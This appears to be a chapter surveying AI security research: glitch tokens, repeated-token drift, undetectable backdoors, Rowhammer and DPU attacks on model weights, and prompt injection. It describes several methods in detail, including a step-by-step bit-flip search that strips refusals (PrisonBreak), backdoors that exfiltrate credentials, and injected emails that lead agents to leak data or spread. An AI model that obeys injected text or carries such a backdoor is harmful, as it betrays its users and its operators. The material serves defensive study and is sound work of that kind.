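Li and colleagues looked for glitch tokens in models' behaviour instead of their weights. They had seven models repeat each token, spell it out and count its characters, and they called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Of the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies, 7,895 were glitch tokens, including "TheNitrome". Text-davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome, but it talked about curry when the questioner left out the space after "The".

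Testing a whole vocabulary this way took more than a week, so Li and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They noticed that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding table, and their tool, GlitchHunter, uses this in a loop:

1. Link each token to the tokens with the most similar embeddings.
2. Divide the resulting graph into clusters.
3. Test for glitch tokens in each cluster, and drop the clusters that seem free of them.
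4. Rebuild the graph from the tokens that remain, and repeat until nothing changes.

GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token. Its precision reached 99%, so almost everything it flagged was a real glitch token, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens. It easily misses those surrounded by normal tokens.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model unsure what to say next. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

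H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If the model is certain, H is 0, and if it spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 tokens, H is about 6.9. GlitchMiner uses the gradient of H to choose which tokens to try next. In tests on ten models, it was more accurate than earlier tools and needed fewer queries. Entropy seems less suited to finding tokens that the model confidently mistakes for other words, because H is low when the model is confident.

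*GlitchProber* (Zhang and Meng, 2024) detects glitch tokens by the unusual attention patterns and activations they cause in the middle layers. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scores tokens without running the model. It breaks the output table into its strongest directions with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, and computes each token's score from the result. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, this picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported. Recovering one known token is a modest test and gives little indication of how many unknown ones the score would find.

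### How common they are now

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the three tasks on every token of ten open models, including recent versions of Qwen and Gemma. In each model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one task, far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of failure. Counting characters is hard for a model that receives whole tokens rather than letters, and 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only that task. If only repetition counts, the share of tokens that fail drops to 6.8% to 9.6%. That is still many times higher than Land and Bartolo's figure, because Tang and colleagues require a byte-exact copy. A model that almost always gets a token slightly wrong fails their test, but it passes Land and Bartolo's if the correct token had a 1% chance.

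The broad definition also includes tokens that the model has surely seen in training. By Li and colleagues' count, glitch tokens made up over 2% of the text in three popular chat datasets, and tokens that common can't all be untrained. Their examples include the ordinary German word "wurden", which Llama 2 repeated as "werden". They also counted GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word as a failure, though its developers arguably wanted it to refuse.

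The narrow definition is better for root-cause analysis because it isolates one fault with one cause, but tokens that fail under the broad definition also tend to cause problems in use. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 failing tokens from each of five models and tested them on three practical tasks: answering a question about the thing named, copying the string, and completing code that contains it. The models failed at least one task for 71% of the tokens, though they would presumably fail on some normal tokens too.

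In a second experiment with a better control, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted. The rate was 6.1% when the GlitchPatch tool passed the same text as ordinary tokens, so the glitch tokens themselves, not the odd strings they stand for, caused most of the unsafe replies.

Glitch tokens suit security methods unusually well because they have two properties that are each rare among learned faults. The test oracle is exact, since the right answer to "repeat this string" is the string. The fault also has a location, because each row of the embedding table belongs to one token.

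### A word repeated too many times

Another failure has no obvious location in the model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that a model told to repeat one word over and over would eventually start producing unrelated text. ChatGPT sometimes produced passages it had memorised from its training data, which made the failure a privacy problem.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the drift to a mechanism that normally helps the model write fluently. Language models give the first token of a text far more attention than its meaning justifies. Researchers call this token an attention sink because it seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

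To create a sink, the model first has to identify which token comes first. Llama 2, the main model in the study, gets no direct signal of a token's absolute position. But each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, and the heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from that of the other tokens. In the next layer, one or two units, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's representation. Later layers then attend to that token heavily.

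Repetition defeats the first step. An attention head outputs a weighted average

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where the weights aⱼ add up to 1

and vⱼ is computed from token j. In the first layer, identical tokens have identical values v. If every token in view is the word "poem", the output is v however the head distributes its weights, which is also what a single "poem" at the start of a text would produce.

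A real prompt has other words before the repetition, but their influence fades as the repetition gets longer. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 words of instructions and n copies of "poem". With 10 copies, the instructions make up half of the average, and with 990 they make up 1%. Yona and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a lone first token. The sink neurons then respond to the copies as if each began a new text.

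The experiments support this account. The number of repetitions needed ranged from 450 in the first Llama model to 4,000 in Llama 3. Switching off the sink neurons shrank the extreme values for both the true first token and the repeated tokens.

In Llama 2, different attention heads do the first-token check for different groups of words. The account therefore also predicted that a sequence of different words from one group would disrupt the same head, even with no word repeated. Tests of such sequences produced the same extreme values. A filter that only blocks repeated words would not catch these sequences.

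### How practical interpretability has become

This kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Switching off a unit to see what changes is similar to what a reverse engineer does in a debugger. Yona and colleagues also patched the network, much as one would patch a compiled program, by holding a sink neuron at a normal value for every token after the first so that later tokens can't become sinks.

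The paper tests three edited models on five standard benchmarks to check for side effects. Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points. The first Llama model lost 1.8 points on one benchmark and hardly changed on the others. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five. The paper calls these changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2 but a little generous for Mistral.

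The patch's side effects are better measured than its effectiveness. The evidence that it prevents drift consists of examples, and Yona and colleagues did not measure how often the attack with different words succeeds. They also say that the link between attention sinks and leaked training data is still unclear. Their example of leakage is a passage on 3D printing that paraphrases a page in the training data of another model, Pythia. A model could write such a passage without having memorised that page.

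This is progress in diagnosis. The explanation identifies particular units, is supported by an experiment that switches them off, and led to a related failure that nobody had reported. It is weaker evidence that interpretability can find failures from scratch, because the project began with a symptom that other people had discovered by prompting. The details also have to be worked out again for each model, because the sink neurons are in different places and the first layer's way of grouping words was specific to Llama 2.

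Researchers who discovered previously unknown failures by inspecting weights found them in the embedding tables, where every row has a label. A unit in the middle of the network has no label, so a researcher who finds an odd one can't easily tell whether it is a defect. For this reason, interpretability currently works best for finding the root cause of a known failure.

### Backdoors

A planted backdoor gives the analyst no such starting point, since the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger.

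Some backdoors are easy to find because they aren't in the weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* describes model files whose chat templates have been altered to add hidden instructions when a user's message contains certain phrases. The template is readable text, so a reviewer who opens it can see the change.

A backdoor in the weights is harder to spot. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five models. It also discusses triggers that depend on the topic of a request, which give a reviewer no fixed string to search for.

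Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications and wants to know whether the classifier has a backdoor. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can flip the decision on any application with a tiny change, say in the last digits of the amount.

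Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. A test D examines a classifier and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. An efficient test that wrongly flags 5% of classifiers without backdoors would also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its results would not help distinguish the two.

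There are two versions of the result, with different assumptions:

| | What the tester can do | Which models it covers | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see the answers | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| White-box | Read all the weights and the training data | Two kinds of simple network built on random features | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden patterns in random graphs, are hard |

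In the black-box version, a tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing examples of successful triggers doesn't help the tester make new ones. In the white-box version, the dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

Both proofs show that an attacker could hide a backdoor perfectly under certain conditions, but not that real attackers do so. The white-box proof does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, including today's language models. The black-box proof covers any classifier but assumes that the tester never looks inside it.

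The white-box result also limits what verifiers for neural networks can achieve. Suppose a training method always produced robust classifiers, and someone had an undetectable backdoor for it. A sound verifier could never prove a backdoored classifier robust, because it isn't. If the verifier were also efficient and could often prove honestly trained classifiers robust, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. An efficient, sound verifier would therefore have to answer "unknown" for nearly all the honestly trained classifiers as well.

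Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that show the model when to misbehave. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this method cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. The model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so the defender could run the same training and learn it too. If the planted backdoor errs on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule is also wrong at most 5% of the time.

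Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The defender needs examples of triggers, but someone inspecting a downloaded model normally has none. Kaneko's result is about identifying the trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attackers who write to the weights directly.

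In practice, then, most poisoned models should be easier to analyse than the theory's worst case, but defenders still lack a dependable method. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that backdoors have survived standard safety training and that researchers have not agreed on a defence that is practical at scale. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A scanner may well catch backdoors planted by careless attackers, but a model that passes could still contain one that was planted carefully.

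### Checking where a model came from

Two demonstrations from October 2026 suggest that planting a backdoor takes few resources. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The model then worked inside OpenAI's programming tool, Codex CLI, and handed over a project's credentials when it encountered the trigger. ProjectDiscovery's researchers think almost none of the security tools companies now run would detect this.

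The other demonstration, BadEngram, came from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. Some newer models have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training, and BadEngram plants its backdoor there. In one controlled experiment, the attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. In a model with 10 billion parameters, that would be 2 million numbers, and nothing would mark them as different from the rest.

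Someone who has the original file can immediately find even a small change of this kind by comparing the two files. Comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each whole file, reveals even a one-bit difference. These comparisons are much less useful if someone has openly retrained or compressed the model, because that legitimate work may have altered most of the weights.

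Microsoft and NVIDIA base their advice on this asymmetry. In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, they tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking the publisher's cryptographic signature before testing the model. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. They argue that behavioural tests cannot establish which model is being tested.

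The advice is sound, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs give a theoretical reason for it. But a signature shows only that the publisher released the file. The dishonest company in the loan example could sign its backdoored classifier, and an honest publisher could sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. To cover those cases, a buyer would need evidence about the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers that the buyer supplied or could check. Such proofs take far more computation than the training, and they don't help a buyer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. A signature check also covers only the stored file, so it would miss changes to the weights in memory while the model runs.

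## Injecting hardware faults into a model's weights

Guarantees about software usually assume that memory returns the values the program stored in it. Fault injection deliberately breaks that assumption to see which guarantees fail. For a deployed model, the relevant guarantee is that users get answers from the same network the developer trained and tested.

### Rowhammer

Computers and graphics cards keep most of their working data in DRAM, memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Opening a row to read it disturbs the neighbouring rows slightly and makes them leak faster. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens one row thousands of times before the next refresh, which can flip a few bits in the neighbouring rows. The program reads only memory that it is allowed to read, but it changes data that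 may belong to someone else.

The attack has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that a first flip takes about 139,000 row openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the later DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in LPDDR4. Manufacturers responded with chips that detect frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows.

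An attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, so they have to profile the memory first and then get the victim's data placed on a weak cell. *TFL* (2026) describes an attack on language models that did this on a test machine with 5.49 million flippable bits. About half could flip from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0.

### One bit in a 16-bit weight

Many language models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the mantissa m. For ordinary values, the number they represent is

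(−1)ˢ × (1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

The weight 0.5 has an exponent field of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a mantissa of zero. Flipping a single bit has these effects:

| Bit flipped | Stored pattern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
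| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

If the input to this weight is 0.1, the last flip raises the product from 0.05 to about 3,277, which is far larger than everything else in the unit's sum. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and only a flip from 0 to 1 does this damage. A weight from 1 up to 2 becomes infinity or NaN instead. In the 32-bit format, 1.5 becomes NaN, although *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the result as 3.1 × 10³⁸.

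Even a flip in the top exponent bit can be harmless. If the weight is negative and its input positive, the unit's sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the network loses only that unit. This may be why only about half of the weights were vulnerable to such a flip in the earlier simulation study Terminal Brain Damage.

### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show that Rowhammer works on the memory of a separate graphics card, where most large models run. It used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

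The team first had to work out where the rows were. DRAM is divided into banks, and each bank can have only one row open at a time. Nvidia doesn't publish which addresses share a bank, and even an administrator can't see the card's physical addresses, so the team timed pairs of reads. Reading two addresses in different rows of the same bank takes longer, because the memory has to close one row before it opens the other. Mapping one bank this way took about four hours.

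The team next had to open rows faster. A read from the card's memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, so a simple loop can open rows only about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds. That gives each of 20 rows about 5,000 openings, which is too few. The team reached about 620,000 openings in the same time by dividing the reads among groups of threads, which graphics processors are built to run in parallel.

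They also added pauses to keep the hammering in step with the card's refreshes, which showed that a full refresh takes about 23 milliseconds. One weak cell flipped consistently when the pattern had 17 or more rows and never with fewer, so the chip's defence seems to track 16 rows per bank. With 24 rows, the program could open each row about 16,000 times per refresh period, more than the roughly 12,300 needed to flip the weakest cells.

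The search took 30 hours per bank and found eight flippable bits in four banks. The same method flipped no bits on an RTX 3080 laptop card or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. Those cards may still be vulnerable, because the team tried a limited set of patterns and the A100's memory corrects single flips internally, which could have hidden some.

For the attack on a network, Lin and colleagues assumed the attacker and victim take turns on the same card. The attacker releases the block of memory that contains a weak cell just before the victim loads a model, and a widely used memory manager immediately gives that block to the victim. The attack shifts the model up to 50 times, each time by a random distance, so that the weak cell lands on a different weight. It doesn't look for important weights.

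They tried four of the flips on five image classifiers, whose accuracy was originally between 57% and 80%. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit. In the worst case for each network, these lowered accuracy to 0.12% or less, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The paper's "up to 80%" is therefore a fall in percentage points, and every network lost at least 99% of its original accuracy. With one of these flips, eight attempts were enough on average. The other two flips changed the mantissa and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

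Error-correcting memory (ECC) would have stopped this attack. It stores extra check bits that let the card repair one wrong bit per block, and each of the eight flips was the only one in its block. ECC was off in these experiments, as it often is in practice, because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.

### Choosing the bits in a language model

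A classifier that suddenly guesses at random is easy to notice. To change a model's behaviour and keep it otherwise useful, an attacker has to find the few bits that matter among billions of weights. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, searched for bits whose flips make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. The search repeats three steps:

1. Use the gradient to find the weights that most affect the attacker's goal.
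2. Flip the bits of those weights one at a time and measure the effect of each flip.
3. Keep the best flip and start again with the altered model.

The second step is needed because, as in the search for jailbreak suffixes, the gradient is unreliable for large changes such as a flipped exponent bit. The search also can't pick all the bits at once, because two flips that help individually may not help together.

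Coalson and colleagues first chose flips only to make the reply open by agreeing, as the suffix search does. Some models agreed and then refused anyway, and others repeated "sure" endlessly. In the final version, the researchers therefore also scored the text after the opening, and they favoured flips that left the model's general abilities intact. Finding 25 bits to flip in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 would have taken about 177 days on one graphics processor, but shortcuts reduced this to about nine days.

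Flipping 5 to 25 bits was enough to jailbreak each of ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The altered models complied with 80% to 98% of harmful requests and did almost as well as before on ordinary tasks. The search for these flips could choose any bit, but Rowhammer can flip only some bits in real memory. The physical test, on an A6000 with ECC off, was therefore limited to those bits. With only two weak locations in the card's memory, the attack still jailbroke five models, with success rates of 69% to 91%. The setup moves idle jobs to the host computer's memory and back, which presumably lets the attacker place a new weight on the same weak cell each time.

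As with edited chat formats, someone who only wants harmful text could retrain an open model instead, so the attack mainly threatens companies that serve the model to other people. It also shows that behaviour instilled over a whole stage of safety training can depend on a handful of weights. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer flips, and the weights that compute what each token contributes to an attention head's average were especially vulnerable.

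*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* targets models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks and makes them generate text without stopping. *SBFA* (2025) claims to break a language model with a single flip. But much of this research simulates the flips in software and assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates those studies from the few that used Rowhammer on real memory. Besides PrisonBreak, the physical attacks include DeepHammer, which degraded networks in ordinary computer memory, and OneFlip, which planted a backdoor with one flip without tampering with the model file.

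Flipping bits in the surrounding software can have a very different effect from flipping bits in the weights. Some engines compile parts of their own code while they run, and *JITterFlip* (2026) flips bits in that code. One of its attacks makes the service much slower but leaves every answer correct. An attack on the weights needs knowledge of the particular model and works by changing the numbers it computes.

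### Getting past error correction

Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction (ECC), which was reasonable while bit flips were rare. Hu and colleagues later tested 25 cards and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable. By hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row, they raised the number of flips per bank from two to an average of 129.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three GPUHammer researchers, then reached 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The earlier attacks opened decoy rows as often as the rows that caused the flips. GPUThor concentrates on the latter, after the team learned how to stop the card from merging repeated reads and found that the chip's defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals.

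At that rate, several flips sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. The card's ECC can correct one flip in a block and detect two. Three flips can produce the same error pattern as a single flip elsewhere, in which case the ECC changes the wrong bit and the card continues with bad data. With ECC off, the team counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards. With ECC on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one forced a reset. The card also took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting a double flip, long enough for a program to use the corrupted data.

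The team used these errors to alter page tables, which record what memory each program may use, and so took over the host computer from an unprivileged program. The researchers could turn on ECC only in the A6000, because they rented the other cards, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack worked with ECC enabled on all four. GPUThor's demonstrations did not target a model, but an attacker who controls the whole machine can write any value to any weight, without having to find useful bits that happen to flip.

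The vulnerable cards are from a generation Nvidia launched in 2020. According to The Next Web, the researchers saw no bit flips on cards with newer GDDR7 memory or with HBM, the type in most data-centre cards, though it is unsettled whether the takeover could work on an A100. A driver update doesn't fully fix the problem. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computing, told its members to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. ECC is still worth having because it blocks the weaker attacks and makes the stronger ones much noisier.

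### Changing weights through data-centre hardware

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a more direct way to change a running model. Large servers often contain a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking and security for the server. A DPU can read and write the server's memory without going through the server's processor. Lyakhov, an Eclypsium researcher, had already shown in a conference talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, how to bypass the check on an Nvidia DPU's startup software and then attack the server's memory from the DPU.

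The October demonstration used this kind of access to alter a model's weights on an Nvidia platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the altered model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to the hospital. The change took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either the DPU or the baseboard management controller, another small computer that administrators use to run servers remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. These conditions are substantial but plausible, since another researcher had disclosed several flaws in such controllers that summer. Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections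 exist but says their effect depends on how customers configure them.

Two outside experts found the work credible, and one called it fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. That seems right, and it supports Nvidia's point about novelty, though the attacker's use of that access is new. CNN's account includes no measurements, such as how many weights changed or how the model did on other questions, so it shows that targeted changes are possible but not how reliable they are.

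### A wrong weight raises no error

A flipped bit in a C program's pointer often crashes the program. A weight has no such safeguard, because every 16-bit pattern except those for infinity and NaN is a valid number, and the engine multiplies by 32,768 the same way it multiplies by 0.5. Large random damage usually shows in the output, as it did in GPUHammer's classifiers. But a few well-chosen changes can leave the model fluent and its test scores nearly intact, so a company that monitors only accuracy could miss them. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) likewise finds that a fall in accuracy doesn't fully describe a flip's effect, because the pattern of affected inputs also matters.

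A hardware fault in a model's weights is much easier to check for and repair than a fault that came from training. The right value of every weight is in the original file, and weights shouldn't change while a model is answering requests. The operator can compute a hash of the weights in memory at intervals, compare it with the hash taken at loading, and reload the model if they differ. This takes time, and it misses a change that the attacker makes and reverses between checks. An attacker who controls the host could also falsify the result, so the check is safer on separate hardware.

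When a model gives one inexplicable answer, restarting the server before computing the hash of the weights in memory may fix the problem but destroy the only evidence of its cause, because the restart reloads the correct weights.

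## Instructions hidden in the data a model reads

An attacker who can't modify a model's weights may still be able to change its behavior by writing something it will read. This is called prompt injection, and security engineers usually explain it by comparing it to older flaws that let data act as commands.

### Data that becomes a command

The best known of these flaws is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A shop's website might look up orders by pasting the surname a customer types into a command:

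```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

A customer called O'Brien breaks this by accident. The apostrophe in her name closes the quotation after the O, and the database treats the rest of her name as part of the command. She only gets an error message, but an attacker could put a command after the apostrophe and read or change the whole database.

The cure is a parameterised query:

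```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the surname, then uses the surname only as a value to look for. Nothing in the surname can change the command, so the programmer doesn't have to guess which characters are dangerous.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that reads: "The meeting is now on Thursday. Please reply to say whether you can come." A good summary reports that the sender wants a reply. If the assistant sends the reply, it has treated the sender's words as its user's instructions. The user's request and the email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because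 it leads web developers to expect a fix like the parameterised query when there may never be one.

The chat template's markers distinguish the user's text from a tool's, such as an email reader's, and training teaches the model to give the tool's text less authority. But the model's response to these markers is only learned, and other cues can outweigh them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles, including the user, a tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they tested it on a conversation about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and this didn't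 change when they wrapped the whole conversation in the user's markers.

The model seems to identify a speaker largely by style. An attack that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after the text was rewritten to keep the argument and remove the style. This is stronger evidence than the classifier alone, because it shows that changing the style changes what the model does.

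*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares the problem with the telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control tones on the same line as the conversation. Anyone who could whistle at 2,600 hertz could make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. According to a passage of the essay quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, the same separation won't work for a language model, since much of its usefulness comes from letting data change what it does. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. An agent that ignored every instruction in the data it read could not buy anything there.

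### From chatbots to agents

In the earliest prompt injections, attackers typed the text themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that attackers could instead plant it in material that someone else's application would read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. They named this indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, text invisible to a person viewing a web page influenced the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar when it read the page. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running a stranger's code.

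They also described what could happen once models had tools. An email assistant could read an injected message, search the mailbox for private data and send it to the attacker. It could also forward the message to everyone in the address book, and their assistants would do the same, spreading the text like a computer worm. An injection saved in an assistant's long-term memory could take effect again in later conversations.

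At the time, many of these were forecasts, because most chatbots could do little except talk. Agents now send messages, spend money and edit files. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which an email invitation let attackers locate the recipient, take data and switch on a boiler. The possible damage depends mainly on which tools the agent has. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct use of those tools.

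### How far the comparison with memory corruption holds

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection with memory corruption, the family of attacks that includes the buffer overflow. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which is how part of a long message could take control of the C function with the unchecked copy. An email that redirects an assistant likewise starts as data and ends up controlling the system.

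Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders can't win by blocking one attack at a time. A short phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. In ordinary software, programmers escaped a similar cycle of attacks and fixes by moving to languages such as Rust, which check that a program cannot write outside its own memory.

The comparison is a good argument against patching individual phrases, but a poor guide to fixing the problem, because a language model has no boundary between data and instructions to enforce. C programs do have one, and an overflow crosses it because of a bug. Hardware can help enforce it. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory and stop programs from misusing them.

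To exploit an overflow, the attacker must also know how far the return address is from the buffer and what to write there, so address randomisation makes the attack harder. Prompt injection involves no addresses, and countless wordings of the same request may work, which is why David C warns against filters that look for known phrases. Prompt injection is also less predictable. The right bytes overwrite the return address every time if the program is in the same state, but an injected sentence may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a system is safe.

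The biggest difference is that AI models have no equivalent of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory-safety bugs. No known training method guarantees that text in one part of a model's input can't act as an instruction.

People also disagree about what the history of memory corruption implies for prompt injection. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have with buffer overflows. Williams-King and colleagues point out that memory errors still make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, after decades of research. The optimistic forecast seems plausible only if the layers are outside the model, because many defences against overflows relied on a boundary between instructions and data that models lack.

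### What a parser can check

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, addresses injection by holding that a program should define the inputs it accepts as a formal language. Before acting on an input, the program should check all of it against that definition and reject it if it doesn't match. Programs that check their input piecemeal can behave in ways nobody designed. LangSec researchers call the result a weird machine because an attacker can in effect program it by sending it data.

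This rule can't filter the emails an assistant reads. A message about Thursday's meeting and one that asks for a bank password are both valid English, so no grammar separates them. Von Hippel and Miyazono argue in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025) that the rule is more useful for a model's output. Applications often ask a model for a tool call or for structured output, such as a name and an age in fixed fields, and both have a precise format. At one company that routes requests to language models, 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls.

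A model asked to follow a format may not do so. With constrained decoding, the inference engine enforces the format by excluding every next token that would break it. A parser can then apply narrower rules to the output. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe systems that let a model write SQL and run whatever it writes, so an attacker can turn a prompt injection into an SQL injection. A safer system would accept only a small subset of SQL, such as commands that can read orders but not delete them. This restores some of the protection of the parameterised query, but applies it to the model's output rather than its input.

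The limit is that a valid command can still be the wrong one. Suppose the assistant produces this tool call:

```json
{"tool": "send_email", "to": "ann@example.com", "body": "See you on Thursday."}
```

A parser can confirm that the recipient's address is well formed and appears in the user's contacts, but it can't determine whether the user wanted to send the email or a stranger's message prompted it. The parser may also have bugs. Von Hippel and Miyazono note that developers often write these parsers piecemeal and run them alongside the main application without isolating them. A manipulated model could then produce output that exploits an ordinary software vulnerability in the parser.

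### Testing whole products

Testing the model alone will miss some failures, because an attack can pass through several components. Microsoft's AI red team, which includes Bullwinkel and colleagues, attacks the company's own products to find flaws before outsiders do. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

They start with the harm an attack could cause and work backwards to ways of causing it. For each finding they record the system, the person they are imitating, the steps of the attack, the weakness and the impact. In their example, a scammer emails hidden text to someone whose assistant summarises email, and the text makes the assistant include a malicious link in the summary. The weakness is that the model treats the hidden text as instructions, and the impact depends on what happens when the victim clicks the link.

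In one real operation, a team first used prompts in languages with little training data to discover the names of internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that simple methods like these often work at least as well as gradient searches.

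Another operation found a flaw in a video-processing application that was unrelated to its model. The application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video library, and a specially made video file could make the server send requests to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The developers removed the known flaw by updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network. No comparable fix exists for the email assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input.

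The report is one company's account of cases it chose to publish, and it gives no success rates, so it shows what kinds of attack are possible but not how common they are. It is still good evidence for testing the whole product, because an attack on the model alone would have missed the old video library and a conventional scan would have missed the email problem.

### Recording why an attack worked

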